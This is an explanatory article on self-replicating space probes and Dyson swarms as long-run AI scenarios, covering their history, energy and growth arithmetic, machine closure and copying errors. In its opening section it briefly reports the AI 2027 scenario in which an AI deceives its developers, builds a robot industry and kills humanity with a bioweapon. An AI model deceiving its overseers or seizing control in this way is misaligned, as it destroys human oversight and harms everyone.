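# Self-replicating space probes and Dyson spheres as long-run scenarios for advanced AI

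## The scenario and the quantities it rests on

Self-replicating space probes and Dyson spheres are hypothetical technologies for using the matter and energy of space on a very large scale. A self-replicating machine, or replicator, builds a working copy of itself from materials it finds. A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that carries a replicator to another star system, where it makes and launches more probes. A Dyson sphere is any arrangement of collectors that captures a large share of a star's light. The most commonly discussed version, the Dyson swarm, consists of many separate collectors in orbit. Nobody has built either technology or has a blueprint that a factory could follow. Some writers expect a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, to bring about both within years of its arrival.

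In broad outline, the scenario begins when AI systems take over AI research, improve quickly, and then take over research and engineering in general. They direct robots that mine, manufacture and build more robots, so the supply of human workers no longer limits industrial growth. As growth on Earth runs into limits, industry spreads to the Moon, Mercury or the asteroids and turns their material into solar collectors around the Sun. Part of the captured power launches probes, which repeat the process at other stars.

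Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, expects "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" a year or two after superhuman AI agents begin inventing in large numbers. The passage appears in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. AI 2027, a detailed story of how superintelligence might arrive, has two endings that both include expansion into space. In one, an AI that has deceived its developers builds up a robot industry, kills humanity with a bioweapon and launches von Neumann probes. In the other, a small committee of humans keeps control of the leading AI and makes a deal that gives a rival Chinese system resources in deep space, and rockets launch in this ending too.

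The business press has reported similar ideas from Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX. Business Today's *'Just 1 millionth of the Sun's power'* (2026) reports that he said in June 2026 that a tiny share of the Sun's energy could power AI far smarter than humanity. By October he was suggesting that humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

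### A chain of claims

The scenario bundles together claims of quite different kinds.

| Step | What has to be true | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates research | AI systems can do the work of inventing and designing, much faster than people | AI capability |
| Machines automate industry | Robots can mine, refine, build and repair with little human labour, and their number doubles quickly | AI capability, engineering |
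| Industry moves into space | Factories can run on other bodies with few imports from Earth | Engineering |
| A swarm captures much of the Sun's power | The solar system holds enough material, lifting it costs an affordable amount of energy, and the swarm can shed its heat | Physics, then engineering |
| Probes carry the process to other stars | A probe can cross the distance, slow down and copy itself on arrival | Physics, then engineering |
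| Somebody does all this | An AI, or the people who direct it, prefer expansion to other uses of the same resources, and nobody stops them | Motive |

Arithmetic can settle much of the physics today. Engineering claims need designs, prototypes and tests. Claims about AI capability rest on trends in existing systems and on arguments about how much intelligence can speed up the work. Claims about motive are the hardest to check because they concern the aims of systems that do not exist yet and of whoever would own them. Confirming one kind of claim does little to support the others. For example, knowing the Sun's power output does not show that an AI could run a mine.

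Epoch AI divides the AI version of the argument in a similar way. The first claim is that once AIs do all AI research, they will far surpass human experts. The second is that enough such AIs could then build the exotic technologies in a couple of years. Epoch finds the first claim quite plausible but objects to the second, which assumes that technology is held back mainly by a shortage of very able workers, even though hardly anyone has worked out how hard a Dyson sphere or a self-replicating probe would be to develop.

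The steps can also happen separately. A civilisation could build a swarm without ever sending a probe, or launch a few probes without building a swarm. AI could transform or end life on Earth without any factories in orbit. The oldest scientific version of the Dyson sphere doesn't involve AI.

### Where the ideas came from

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine in an abstract grid of cells could use a description of itself to build a copy. Arthur Burks completed and published the work in 1966, after von Neumann's death. Others applied the idea to spacecraft, and in 1980 the engineer Robert Freitas published a quantitative design for a self-replicating probe.

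The Dyson sphere takes its name from a one-page astronomy paper by the physicist Freeman Dyson, *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960). Stories in which a civilisation re-engineers its planetary system for energy are older, going back to the 1930s, according to Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*. Dyson wanted a way to find civilisations that send no radio signals. He reasoned that any beings astronomers could observe would probably have been industrial for millions of years and would have expanded to the limits of their matter and energy. Using our own solar system as the model, he put those limits at the mass of Jupiter and the whole output of the Sun.

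Dyson then tried to show that using so much was "not absurd". Industry growing at 1 percent a year expands by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years, a very short time compared with the life of a star. Taking apart a planet the size of Jupiter would require about 10^37 joules, the Sun's total output over 800 years. Spread over a shell at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's mass would form a layer two or three metres thick, with about two tonnes per square metre. Dyson thought this was enough to live in and to hold the machinery for using the light. Such a shell would look like a dark object about as large as the Earth's orbit, at 200 to 300 kelvin, glowing in the infrared at a wavelength of around 10 microns. Dyson proposed that astronomers look for such objects.

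In this account, population pressure drives a species to enclose its star. Dyson expected any industrial species to do so within a few thousand years, barring accidents, but he declined to predict it for humans: "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system." In a 2008 interview he called the idea "a little joke", according to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute later combined the sphere and the probes in one worked plan. Automated machines would dismantle Mercury and turn it into a Dyson swarm, whose power would launch replicating probes at other galaxies. The paper addresses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens if intelligent life is at all common. But it lists artificial intelligence and self-replicators among the technologies the plan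 needs, and writers on AI now cite it as the standard demonstration that such projects are possible.

### Power and growth

The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Human energy supply passed 600 exajoules (6 × 10^20 joules) in 2025, up 1.7 percent from the year before, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. Averaged over the 3.16 × 10^7 seconds in a year, that is about 1.9 × 10^13 watts. The Sun puts out 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, and one second of its output would cover present human use for about 630,000 years.

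Sunlight at Earth's distance carries 1.36 kilowatts per square metre, so the Earth's disc intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, less than a billionth of the Sun's output. The millionth of the Sun's power in Business Today's headline is more than 2,000 times what falls on the whole planet, so it would have to be collected in space.

The Kardashev scale is the usual shorthand for such amounts of power. In 1964 the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev asked how powerful a transmitter would have to be for ordinary radio telescopes to detect it at cosmic distances, and sorted civilisations by the power available to them. *What Kardashev Really Said* (Nielsen, 2014) quotes his original definitions. A Type I civilisation is close to the Earth's level in 1964, about 4 × 10^12 watts. A Type II civilisation can harness the output of its own star, about 4 × 10^26 watts, and Kardashev gave the Dyson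 sphere as an example. A Type III civilisation has energy on the scale of its galaxy, about 4 × 10^37 watts.

Later writers moved the bottom rung. Carl Sagan set Type 1.0 at 10^16 watts and added decimals, while Michio Kaku reserved Type I for a civilisation that uses all the sunlight striking its planet. Hence the common remark that humanity has not yet reached Type I, which, as Nielsen points out, is the opposite of what Kardashev wrote. A formula in the spirit of Sagan's version is

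K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

with P in watts. Present human power use gives K ≈ 0.73, and the full output of the Sun gives K ≈ 2.06. The scale is logarithmic, so that modest-looking gap hides the factor of 20 trillion.

People take a factor of that size seriously because of exponential growth. A quantity that grows by a fixed percentage each year has a fixed doubling time, which in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage. Going from 1.9 × 10^13 to 3.8 × 10^26 watts takes log₂(2 × 10^13), or about 44, doublings, so the total time is about 44 times the doubling time.

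| Doubling time | Time for 44 doublings |
|---|---|
| 70 years (growth of 1 percent a year) | about 3,100 years |
| 41 years (1.7 percent a year, as in 2025) | about 1,800 years |
| 5 years | about 220 years |
| 1 year | about 44 years |
| 1 month | under 4 years |

The top row is close to Dyson's figure. The bottom row is in the range of some recent AI scenarios. Epoch AI cites work by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could build and found that it could double on the scale of weeks. Most of the disagreement between "thousands of years" and "a few years" therefore comes from the assumed doubling time, which physics alone does not determine.

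Every row of the table extrapolates far beyond the historical record, in which world power use has doubled only about five times since 1800. Each row also assumes a constant doubling time, which requires materials, sites and ways of shedding heat to keep pace. On Earth they cannot do so for long, because 13 more doublings would bring human power use close to all the sunlight the planet intercepts. Exponential growth is also easy to overlook until late, since ten doublings before completion the swarm would capture only about a thousandth of the Sun's output.

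### Heat and gravity

Energy does not vanish when a machine uses it. Nearly all of it ends up as waste heat, and in space the only large-scale way to get rid of heat is to radiate it. An ideal black surface at temperature T (in kelvin) radiates

σT⁴ watts per square metre, with σ = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸.

An ideal radiating surface at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, emits about 460 watts per square metre. Emission rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a surface twice as hot emits sixteen times as much, and hotter machinery can shed the same heat with much smaller radiators.

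The same law fixes the temperature of a complete Dyson sphere. Once conditions settle, the sphere must radiate from its outside as much power as the Sun delivers to its inside. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the sphere receives about 1,350 watts per square metre, and setting σT⁴ equal to that gives T ≈ 393 kelvin, hotter than boiling water. At twice the distance, the same power is spread over four times the area, and the temperature falls to about 278 kelvin, about the temperature of a cool spring day. Dyson could therefore place a habitable shell there and expect it to radiate at wavelengths near 10 microns.

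Waste heat is another reason for industry to leave Earth. If factories here, powered by fusion or by energy beamed down from orbit, released as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, the Earth would have to radiate twice as much. Its effective temperature would then rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), from 255 to about 303 kelvin. A warming of nearly 50 degrees would make the planet uninhabitable for most purposes, and much smaller releases of heat would already cause problems.

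Leaving a planet or other body, or lifting material off it, requires escaping its gravity. Escape velocity is the minimum speed at which an object thrown from the surface never falls back. For a body of mass M and radius R, it is v = √(2GM/R), where G is the gravitational constant. The energy needed per kilogram is v²/2.

| Body | Escape velocity | Minimum energy per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 2.4 km/s | 2.8 megajoules |
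| Mercury | 4.3 km/s | 9 megajoules |
| Earth | 11.2 km/s | 63 megajoules |

Nine megajoules is 2.5 kilowatt-hours, which an electric heater uses in a few hours. Rockets use much more than the minimum because they must also lift their own fuel. Plans for moving planetary amounts of material therefore usually rely on a mass driver, an electromagnetic track that launches material off a planet or moon. The Moon and Mercury attract interest because of these figures and because they have no air to slow the load.

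### What is possible and what is likely

All of these calculations concern machines that nobody can build yet. The method for reasoning about them is exploratory engineering, a term from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for theoretical designs of molecular machines. Armstrong and Sandberg define it as working out which techniques are "compatible with known physics" and "could plausibly be reached" by future human scientists. The first condition requires a design to respect constraints such as energy conservation, the strength of materials and the heat budget, and the second requires some route from today's tools to the tools the design needs.

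The physics condition is much easier to check. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that it is far harder to work out when, how or whether anyone could build a nanotechnological device than to show that current physics allows it. They assume that people will eventually be able to do, under their own control, anything that happens in nature, and that people can automate any task they can perform. Neither assumption is outlandish. An acorn weighs about a gram and uses sunlight to grow into a tree that makes more acorns. But it does this in soil and air, surrounded by other living things, and the claim that a machine could do the same on a bare asteroid requires a further assumption.

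Armstrong and Sandberg treat AI and self-replicators as plausibly available "over the next few millennia". They estimate that dismantling Mercury would take only decades, counting from when automated mining and manufacturing equipment is already working on the planet. Cotra's year or two also has to include inventing that equipment. Anyone who cites the physics in *Eternity in six hours* to support a date in the 2030s is adding a strong claim about AI capability that the paper does not make.

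A possibility proof and a forecast therefore need different evidence. A possibility proof needs only one design that works on paper, and the designer can choose heavy, slow or wasteful parts to be on the safe side. If the design holds up, future technology can do at least as much. If it fails, another might still succeed. A forecast has to give a probability and a date, which means asking who would pay, how long development would take, what else people or AIs might do with the same resources, and what could go wrong. Drexler makes a similar distinction in a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*: the method explores "the timeless implications of known physical law" and leaves aside the time-bound results of human actions. Drexler has said that the time needed to reach advanced molecular manufacturing "is unknown", according to the Oxford Martin School's *Don't count on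 nanotechnology to find the 'fix' for C02 emissions*.

Armstrong and Sandberg also set motive aside for most of their paper. They assume a humanity with a burning desire to colonise the universe, though they remark that such devotion to one goal is socially unlikely. They ask why anyone would want to expand only near the end, and they describe everything before that as "a demonstration of possibility".

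Solar power on the ground shows that a correct claim about what physics allows can leave open when it will happen. *Solar power, from futurist speculation to business plan* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) quotes a 1931 article in which Nikola Tesla put the strength of direct sunlight at nearly 7,300 horsepower per acre, very close to the modern value. Tesla saw that a small part of this energy could meet all human demand, and he suggested that photoelectric cells might one day matter. He also explained that the cost of storage made the scheme impractical for the time being. These claims were sound, but they gave no date for when solar power would become practical. In 2025, 94 years later, solar supplied 8.7 percent of the world's electricity, according to the Energy Institute.

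## What counts as a self-replicating machine

How hard it is for a machine to copy itself depends mostly on the materials it finds. A robot in a warehouse full of finished robot parts only has to assemble them, while a robot on a bare asteroid first has to mine, refine, cast, wire and test everything, including the tools for that work. Von Neumann solved the problem of instructions, which both robots share. Engineers have since made much less progress on the materials and parts.

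### Von Neumann's scheme

People have long argued that no machine could copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, collects the usual reasons. One is that machines can only build things simpler than themselves, just as an assembly line makes cars that could never make an assembly line. Another, which is harder to dismiss, is that a machine must carry a description of itself in order to copy itself. Because that description is part of the machine, it must include a description of itself, which must include another, and so on without end.

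Von Neumann avoided the regress by dividing the machine into parts with separate jobs:

- A constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine.
- A copier, B, duplicates a description symbol by symbol without interpreting it.
- A controller, C, runs the other two in the right order.
- A description, written φ(A+B+C), covers the constructor, the copier and the controller, and leaves itself out.

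Copying then takes three steps. The controller feeds the description to the constructor, which builds a new A, B and C. It feeds the same description to the copier, which produces a duplicate. Finally it attaches the duplicate to the new machine and switches the machine on. In symbols, for any machine X,

A + φ(X) → X, and B + φ(X) → φ(X) + φ(X).

If X is A+B+C, the result is a second complete machine with its own description. This avoids the regress because the machine uses the description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as data to copy. The copier duplicates the description, so the description doesn't have to include itself. Living cells similarly use DNA as instructions for making proteins, while separate machinery copies the DNA without translating it. Von Neumann devised his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

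A machine does not need to understand itself to replicate under this scheme. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) uses a similar notation and gives a 3D printer as an example of a constructor. A printer turns a file into an object without understanding what the object is. However, printers can make only a narrow range of things, and none can yet make all the parts of a printer.

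Von Neumann first pictured a machine in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up parts one at a time, throws back any that aren't specified on its tape, and joins the rest together. Then it copies its tape into the offspring and activates the offspring. He found this version hard to treat with mathematical rigour, and his colleague Stanislaw Ulam suggested moving the problem to an abstract grid. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours.

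Von Neumann could prove the result in the grid. If a constructor can build any machine made of a given set of parts, and is made of those parts itself, then it can build a copy of itself once it has its own description. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes one version as a box of 80 by 400 squares with a 150,000-square tail that holds the description. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full implementation in 1995, on a slightly modified grid. It takes 63 billion steps to make one copy.

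The proof shows that self-replication is logically possible. It gives almost no help with building a replicator from rock, because squares in a grid change state when a signal arrives, and nobody has to mine, purify, power or maintain them. The sea of spare parts also leaves out most of this work, since, as Freitas and Gilbreath point out, it supplies the machine with exactly the sophisticated components it needs, ready-made.

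Von Neumann knew how much the choice of parts matters. If the parts are complicated enough, the problem becomes trivial. The NASA team's example was a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an identical robot that lacks only the fuse. At the other extreme, a designer who tries to account for every atom has too much detail to handle. The physical replicators that people have built so far are near the easy end. Freitas mentions devices from the 1950s by Lionel Penrose, Homer Jacobson and Harold Morowitz, which copied themselves in specially prepared surroundings. Later robots also assemble their copies from prefabricated modules, according to *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020).

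### Closure

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a replicating system can supply without imports. It is the usual measure of where a system falls between assembling copies from ready-made parts and building them from bare rock. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, Freitas and Merkle (2004) distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. Matter closure can usefully be split further, because a system may have the right metal but be unable to make a ball bearing from it.

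| Kind of closure | What the system must do for itself |
|---|---|
| Materials | Extract every chemical element and compound it needs from its surroundings |
| Parts | Make every component and put the components together |
| Energy | Produce enough power, in usable form, with equipment it can also reproduce |
| Information | Hold all the instructions and control every step without outside help |

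A fully closed factory needs no deliveries, but it still exchanges material and energy with its surroundings. It gathers its own sunlight and soil, and gives off heat and slag.

The NASA team also asked whether the system could make enough of each part, and make them fast enough, because being able to make one of everything isn't sufficient. A workshop that can make every bearing it contains, but wears out bearings faster than it makes them, will eventually stop working.

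Each attempt to close a gap tends to open others. If the factory can't make its own drill bits, the designer adds a machine that makes drill bits, and that machine has parts of its own. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who presented the lunar factory at a space manufacturing conference, give the condition under which this process ends. Let r be the average number of new kinds of part that the designer must add in order to make each existing kind. A design that begins with N kinds of part grows to

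N + rN + r²N + ... = N / (1 − r),

provided that r is less than 1. At r = 0.5 the list doubles, and at r = 0.9 it grows tenfold. At r = 1 or above it never ends, and closure is impossible with that style of design. Nobody knows r for a real factory. But the formula explains why designers of replicators like crude, standardised parts: a part that existing machines can already make adds nothing to the list.

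For materials, Freitas and Zachary were able to calculate something more definite. They asked how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory must process for each kilogram of new factory. For a single element n, the amount is

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ),

where Oₙ is the element's share of the finished machine, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that the chemistry recovers, which they set at 0.93. An element that makes up 1 percent of the machine but only 0.1 percent of the soil needs about 11 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. If the plant extracts all the elements from the same batch of soil, the scarcest element relative to demand sets the total.

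The amount of lunar soil a factory must dig to copy itself depends heavily on how many elements it contains. A factory that uses the 84 elements of American industry needs 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory for complete materials closure, which means getting every element from local soil. A factory that uses only 18 elements needs 45 kilograms. A 100-tonne factory that copies itself once a year would therefore dig about 820 tonnes a day with 84 elements, or about 12 with 18. Every element list tested reached 90 percent closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. The last few percent require much more soil because they consist of elements that are rare on the Moon. A designer can import those elements or redesign the machine to do without them.

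### Five hard cases

Familiar things fit the definition to different degrees.

| Case | What it supplies for itself | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| A bacterium in sugar water | All its parts, its instructions and its control | Sugar, which other organisms made, and salts |
| An acorn | Wood, leaves, new acorns, instructions; energy from sunlight | Air, water, fertile soil, mild weather |
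| A 3D printer that prints its own plastic parts | Brackets, gears and housings | Motors, electronics, plastic, electricity, and a person to put it together |
| The world economy | Everything it contains, including trained workers | Sunlight and raw materials |
| A crewed ship with a factory | Whatever the factory can make; the crew provides control and repair | Whatever the factory can't make |

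Bacteria and acorns are replicators, but both would die on an asteroid. Humans reproduce too, although Freitas and Merkle note that we fall short of full closure because we have to eat vitamin C, which most other vertebrates make for themselves. A claim that something replicates itself is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the environment. For space industry, the relevant environment is regolith (loose rock and dust), vacuum and sunlight.

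The printer is useful but is a weak replicator. It has some parts closure, almost no materials closure and no information closure, because a person has to buy the motors and assemble the frame. The full replicating system therefore consists of the printer, its owner and much of the electronics industry.

The world economy is the best evidence that complete closure is possible at a modern level of technology. Freitas and Merkle quote Friedman's argument that US factories, as a system, must be able to produce more factories, "or where else did they come from?" Factories depend on people, whom they don't produce, but Freitas and Merkle count a system as self-replicating if it produces all its own structure, whoever controls it. That seems fair as a definition, but the AI scenario needs further evidence because it removes the people. For information closure, Freitas and Merkle point to computer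 viruses, which copy themselves without help from their authors. But a virus runs on a computer that somebody else built and powers, so viruses provide little evidence about whether machines could run a mine without people.

Their other example is Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in iron ore, coal, limestone and rubber, made nearly all the parts of a car, and turned out finished cars. But a car is much simpler than the plant that makes it. To copy itself, the Rouge would also have needed to make furnaces, presses and power stations.

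The crewed ship could count as a replicator only if the crew is included, the factory can build a second ship, and the crew can raise a second crew. Raising and training children takes about twenty years, which would limit the doubling time even if the factory could copy itself in a month.

### The lunar factory and the interstellar probe

The NASA summer study produced the best-known design for a replicator that starts from soil. A 100-tonne "seed" lands on the Moon and unpacks itself over a year. Five paving robots use focused sunlight to melt the soil into basalt slabs, which form a floor 120 metres across. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around it. A chemical plant separates the soil into elements, partly by dissolving it in hydrofluoric acid. A fabrication plant casts parts in basalt and metal and trims them with lasers, and assembly robots turn the parts into more machines. A roof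 of solar cells covers the whole floor and supplies about 1.7 megawatts, although the estimates ranged from 0.47 to 11.5.

According to Freitas and Merkle, the team aimed for 100 percent closure in materials, parts and energy, and allowed for some control from Earth. To achieve this, it dropped many of the rarer elements from the design. Processing all 84 elements would have increased the copying time to between 100 and 1,000 years.

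Freitas and Zachary assumed that the seed would copy itself in one year, so their study doesn't show that a lunar factory would double every year. They write that they "selected" the year as a trial value, for much the same reasons as the seed's mass of 100 tonnes, which was roughly what four Apollo missions could land and fell between earlier estimates. They then checked that 100 tonnes of machinery might plausibly produce 100 tonnes a year. They call the numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle.

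Freitas and Zachary suggest that after 18 years the factory could produce more than four billion tonnes a year, roughly humanity's entire industrial output at the time. This assumes that every new machine helps build the next one as soon as it is ready. If each factory instead builds one copy a year, starting from the same seed with the same productivity and spending the first year on setup, there would be 2^17, or about 131,000, factories after 18 years. Together they would produce 13 million tonnes a year, about 300 times less.

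Freitas's interstellar probe is much larger and slower to replicate. It adapts Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for a fusion-powered craft that would fly past a nearby star. The probe carries a 443-tonne seed, which lands on a small moon of a giant planet. Over 500 years the seed grows into a 346,000-tonne factory with 13 kinds of robot. The factory then spends another 500 years building one new probe, so a generation takes about 1,000 years plus the flight. After the first probe, the same factory could build another every 500 years.

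Most of that time is spent gathering fuel and ore. The new probe weighs 10.7 million tonnes when full, about 24,000 times as much as the seed, and 95 percent of that is helium-3 and deuterium from the planet's atmosphere. The factory digs up 3.9 tonnes of rock every second for five centuries to make the rest. Even so, growing from 443 to 346,000 tonnes takes only 9.6 doublings, or one every 52 years, and Freitas remarks that industry on Earth already grows faster. He too chose the 500 years in advance and sized the factory to fit that schedule.

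| Design | Mass | Copying time | Imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory | 100-tonne seed | 1 year (assumed), after a year of setting up | None intended, apart from some control |
| Freitas's probe | 443-tonne seed in a 10.7-million-tonne probe | About 1,000 years for the first copy | None intended |
| Borgue and Hein's probe | About 70 kilograms | Not stated | About 30 percent of each copy |

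Nobody has built any of the three. The only system we know to have full closure with modern technology is the world economy, whose buildings, roads and machines weigh around a trillion tonnes. Much of that weight is housing and concrete that a robot factory could do without, but the lunar factory is ten billion times lighter. The 30-gram replicator that Armstrong and Sandberg assume for their intergalactic probes is about three million times lighter than the lunar factory. Freitas and Zachary wrote in 1981 that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown, and no later experiment has measured it.

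### A probe that copies part of itself

Borgue and Hein explore what engineers could build with current and near-term technology. Their probe works among the asteroids and stays inside the solar system. A robotic arm scoops up metallic dust, and a printer weighing about 5 kilograms shapes a mixture of metal powder and binder into plates and brackets. The probe fuses these parts with heat, and the arm assembles them.

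The probe can make the structure, antennas and most of the mechanical parts for a copy of itself. The computers, sensors, radios, solar cells, optics and wiring come from Earth, and each copy takes a set from the stock on board. In the design's mass breakdown, 47 of the probe's 70 kilograms are copyable, or roughly 70 percent.

The economic case for this is weaker than the percentage suggests. An ordinary probe, which needs no mine or printer, weighs only 25 kilograms. Each copy of the replicating probe uses about 21 kilograms of parts from Earth, so it saves just 4 kilograms of launch mass. It therefore takes about 17 copies to offset the 70 kilograms of the original, the same break-even point that Borgue and Hein report. Raising the replicated share to 75 percent cuts this to 7 copies, and 90 percent cuts it to 4. The comparison covers only launch costs, and Borgue and Hein acknowledge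 that a replicating probe might cost more to develop.

Borgue and Hein thought in 2020 that a partially self-replicating probe could fly within ten years. They named AI, 3D printing in very low gravity and asteroid mining as the technologies holding back more complete replication. AI has since advanced much more than the other two. Borgue and Hein left the copying process for later work, including how long a copy would take.

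### Why microchips come last

In all these designs, the chips are the most awkward component because the equipment that makes them is so much heavier than they are. Freitas and Merkle quote Friedman as describing many tons of machinery for a few ounces of chips, and they put the ratio of machine to product at about 35,000 to 1. A replicator that makes its own chips has to carry this machinery and be able to copy it, including the lenses, pumps, ultra-pure chemicals and precision stages, which all add to the list of parts.

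The NASA team's 100-tonne lunar seed included a 7-tonne plant for making chips, based on the electronics of 1980. A single lithography machine that prints the finest patterns on today's chips weighs about 150 tonnes, more than the whole seed, and a chip factory contains hundreds of other tools. A replicator could use older, coarser chips, which are easier to make, but it would then have less computing power for the same mass and electricity. That is a disadvantage for a machine that has to run itself.

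Shipping the chips is much easier than making them on site, as long as Earth is within reach. Engineers call imported parts "vitamins" when they are light, essential and hard to make on site. Ball bearings and precision instruments are often included too.

Freitas and Merkle think machines that build with individual atoms would avoid the mismatch between tool and product. A molecular arm that Drexler designed has about 50 parts and four million atoms, so it is only about 50 times heavier than its average part. If it placed a million atoms a second, it could handle its own mass in about four seconds. This depends on someone being able to make the arm, which so far exists only as a design.

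### What 96 percent closure would cost

Studies of space manufacturing from around 1980 put achievable closure at 90 to 96 percent. Those studies looked at factories that make other products, such as solar cells, and none of them designed a factory that copies itself. Suppose all the same that a 100-tonne replicator reached 96 percent. Each copy would then need

100 tonnes × (1 − 0.96) = 4 tonnes

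from Earth, a 25-fold saving over shipping the whole factory. A million copies, which take about 20 doublings, would need

1,000,000 × 4 tonnes = 4 million tonnes.

Delivering 4 million tonnes at 100 tonnes per landing takes 40,000 landings. Half of them fall in the last doubling, so with a doubling time of one year, 20,000 landings have to take place in the final year.

| Closure | Imports per copy | Imports for a million copies |
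|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10 tonnes | 10 million tonnes |
| 96 percent | 4 tonnes | 4 million tonnes |
| 99 percent | 1 tonne | 1 million tonnes |
| 99.9 percent | 100 kilograms | 100,000 tonnes |

The imports double whenever the factories do. Another 20 doublings at 96 percent closure would require four trillion tonnes of goods from Earth, several times the mass of everything people have built. With any fixed closure below 100 percent, industry on the Moon can grow only as fast as the industry on Earth that supplies it. A plan for very large structures therefore has to raise closure over time. Philip Metzger and colleagues at NASA proposed something like this in 2012. Their plan would start with crude machines and many imports, and each generation would make a larger share of the next, until the industry could support itself after 20 to 40 years.

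A probe at another star cannot be resupplied with "vitamins", the parts it cannot make itself. It can carry a stock of them, but if it leaves with enough for 100 copies, it will have at most 100 descendants, however quickly they multiply. A partly closed design could therefore be good enough for building a swarm around the Sun but useless for spreading across the galaxy.

### Ellery's optimistic case

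Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, states his view in the title of his 2022 paper, *Self-replicating probes are imminent*. His group has 3D-printed electric motors. Motors drive nearly every pump, drill, conveyor and robot joint, so a system that could print motors and control circuits from local materials would have much of what it needs to make machines in general. For the circuits, Ellery reports that the group has identified a way to print neural-network hardware from a similar range of materials. Printed circuits would remove the need for a chip factory, but they would presumably be much slower and larger than conventional chips.

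Ellery also thinks modern methods could simplify Freitas's 1980 factory. Printing combines making parts with some of their assembly. Electrochemical processing replaces several refining steps, adaptable robot arms can both assemble and repair, and just-in-time production removes the need for a warehouse. Removing a machine from the design helps with closure because the factory no longer has to make that machine's parts.

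"Imminent" goes well beyond the evidence. The group has made motors on Earth, and Ellery says only that such motors might be made from extraterrestrial material. He describes a way to print the circuitry, which is still some way short of a printed controller running a printed machine. The remaining test is to combine all the steps, starting with raw soil and ending with a printer that has printed another printer.

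Work on single steps continues. In 2025 Felix Lang's group at the University of Potsdam made solar cells on glass that it had melted from imitation moon dust. The glass accounts for nearly all the weight, and the thin light-absorbing layer used chemicals from Earth. This is another vitamin design, in which the heavy, simple parts are made from local material and the light, difficult ones come from Earth. The result is evidence for high materials closure for solar power on the Moon, but it has much less bearing on whether a machine could build the furnace and the coating equipment.

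### Errors in the instructions

Even if engineers solve all of this, a line of replicators might still fail because the copies get worse. The biologist Axel Kowald has argued that accumulated errors would end a line of self-replicating probes, a process that biologists call error catastrophe. In his argument, each generation copies its instructions from the one before, including any mistakes. If mistakes appear faster than anything removes them, the instructions eventually stop describing a working machine.

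A rough calculation shows when this would happen. Let L be the length of the description in bits and p the chance of miscopying a bit. The chance of a perfect copy is about e^(−pL). If every error is fatal and each machine makes m copies, the line grows only when

m × e^(−pL) > 1.

Freitas and Zachary estimate that a description of the lunar factory takes 272 billion bits, which would fit on a memory card. If one bit in a billion is copied wrongly, each copy of the description contains about 272 errors. By the strict standard that a single error makes a copy fail, practically none would work. For a machine that makes two copies, the error rate has to be below about one in 400 billion for at least one copy to work on average.

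Standard error correction can achieve this reliability. One method is to store three copies of the description and set each bit by majority vote. If each bit has an error probability p of 10^-9 and errors in the copies are independent, the probability that two of the three are wrong at the same place is about 3p², or 3 in 10^18. The chance of any error in copying the whole description is then less than one in a million. More elaborate codes are more reliable and need less storage. The parent can also compute a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit, for the offspring's copy, compare it with the original's, and leave the offspring switched off if the two differ. During a long flight, the machine can repeat the check every few days and repair radiation damage before a second copy develops an error in the same place.

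This answers the argument as it applies to digital instructions. Errors don't have to accumulate, because each generation can restore the original text exactly, which no animal can do with its own DNA. This requires that the errors be reasonably independent and that the checking circuits work.

Life survives imperfect copying because selection removes the worst copies. Self-replicating machines could persist that way too, but selection would favour the machines that copy themselves best, whether or not they still do what their builders wanted. A designer who wants the machines to keep serving their purpose therefore has a strong reason to use error correction.

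### Faults in the hardware

A machine built from a perfect description can still be bad, because bearings wear, chips fail in radiation, and a worn lathe cuts inaccurate parts. Checksums catch errors in the description but not these hardware faults, which seem to me the more serious difficulty.

Whether such faults build up from one generation to the next depends on how the machine copies. Richard Laing, a member of the NASA team, studied machines that carry no description and instead inspect themselves and reproduce what they find. Such a machine would copy its own wear and damage. In von Neumann's scheme, the machine builds its offspring from a description, so a dent in the parent need not appear in the offspring. Errors in the tools can still accumulate, however. If each generation cuts its gauges 1 percent less accurately than the last, only about half the accuracy is left after 70 generations.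 To prevent this, the machines can calibrate against something that doesn't wear, such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom, and reject parts that fail inspection.

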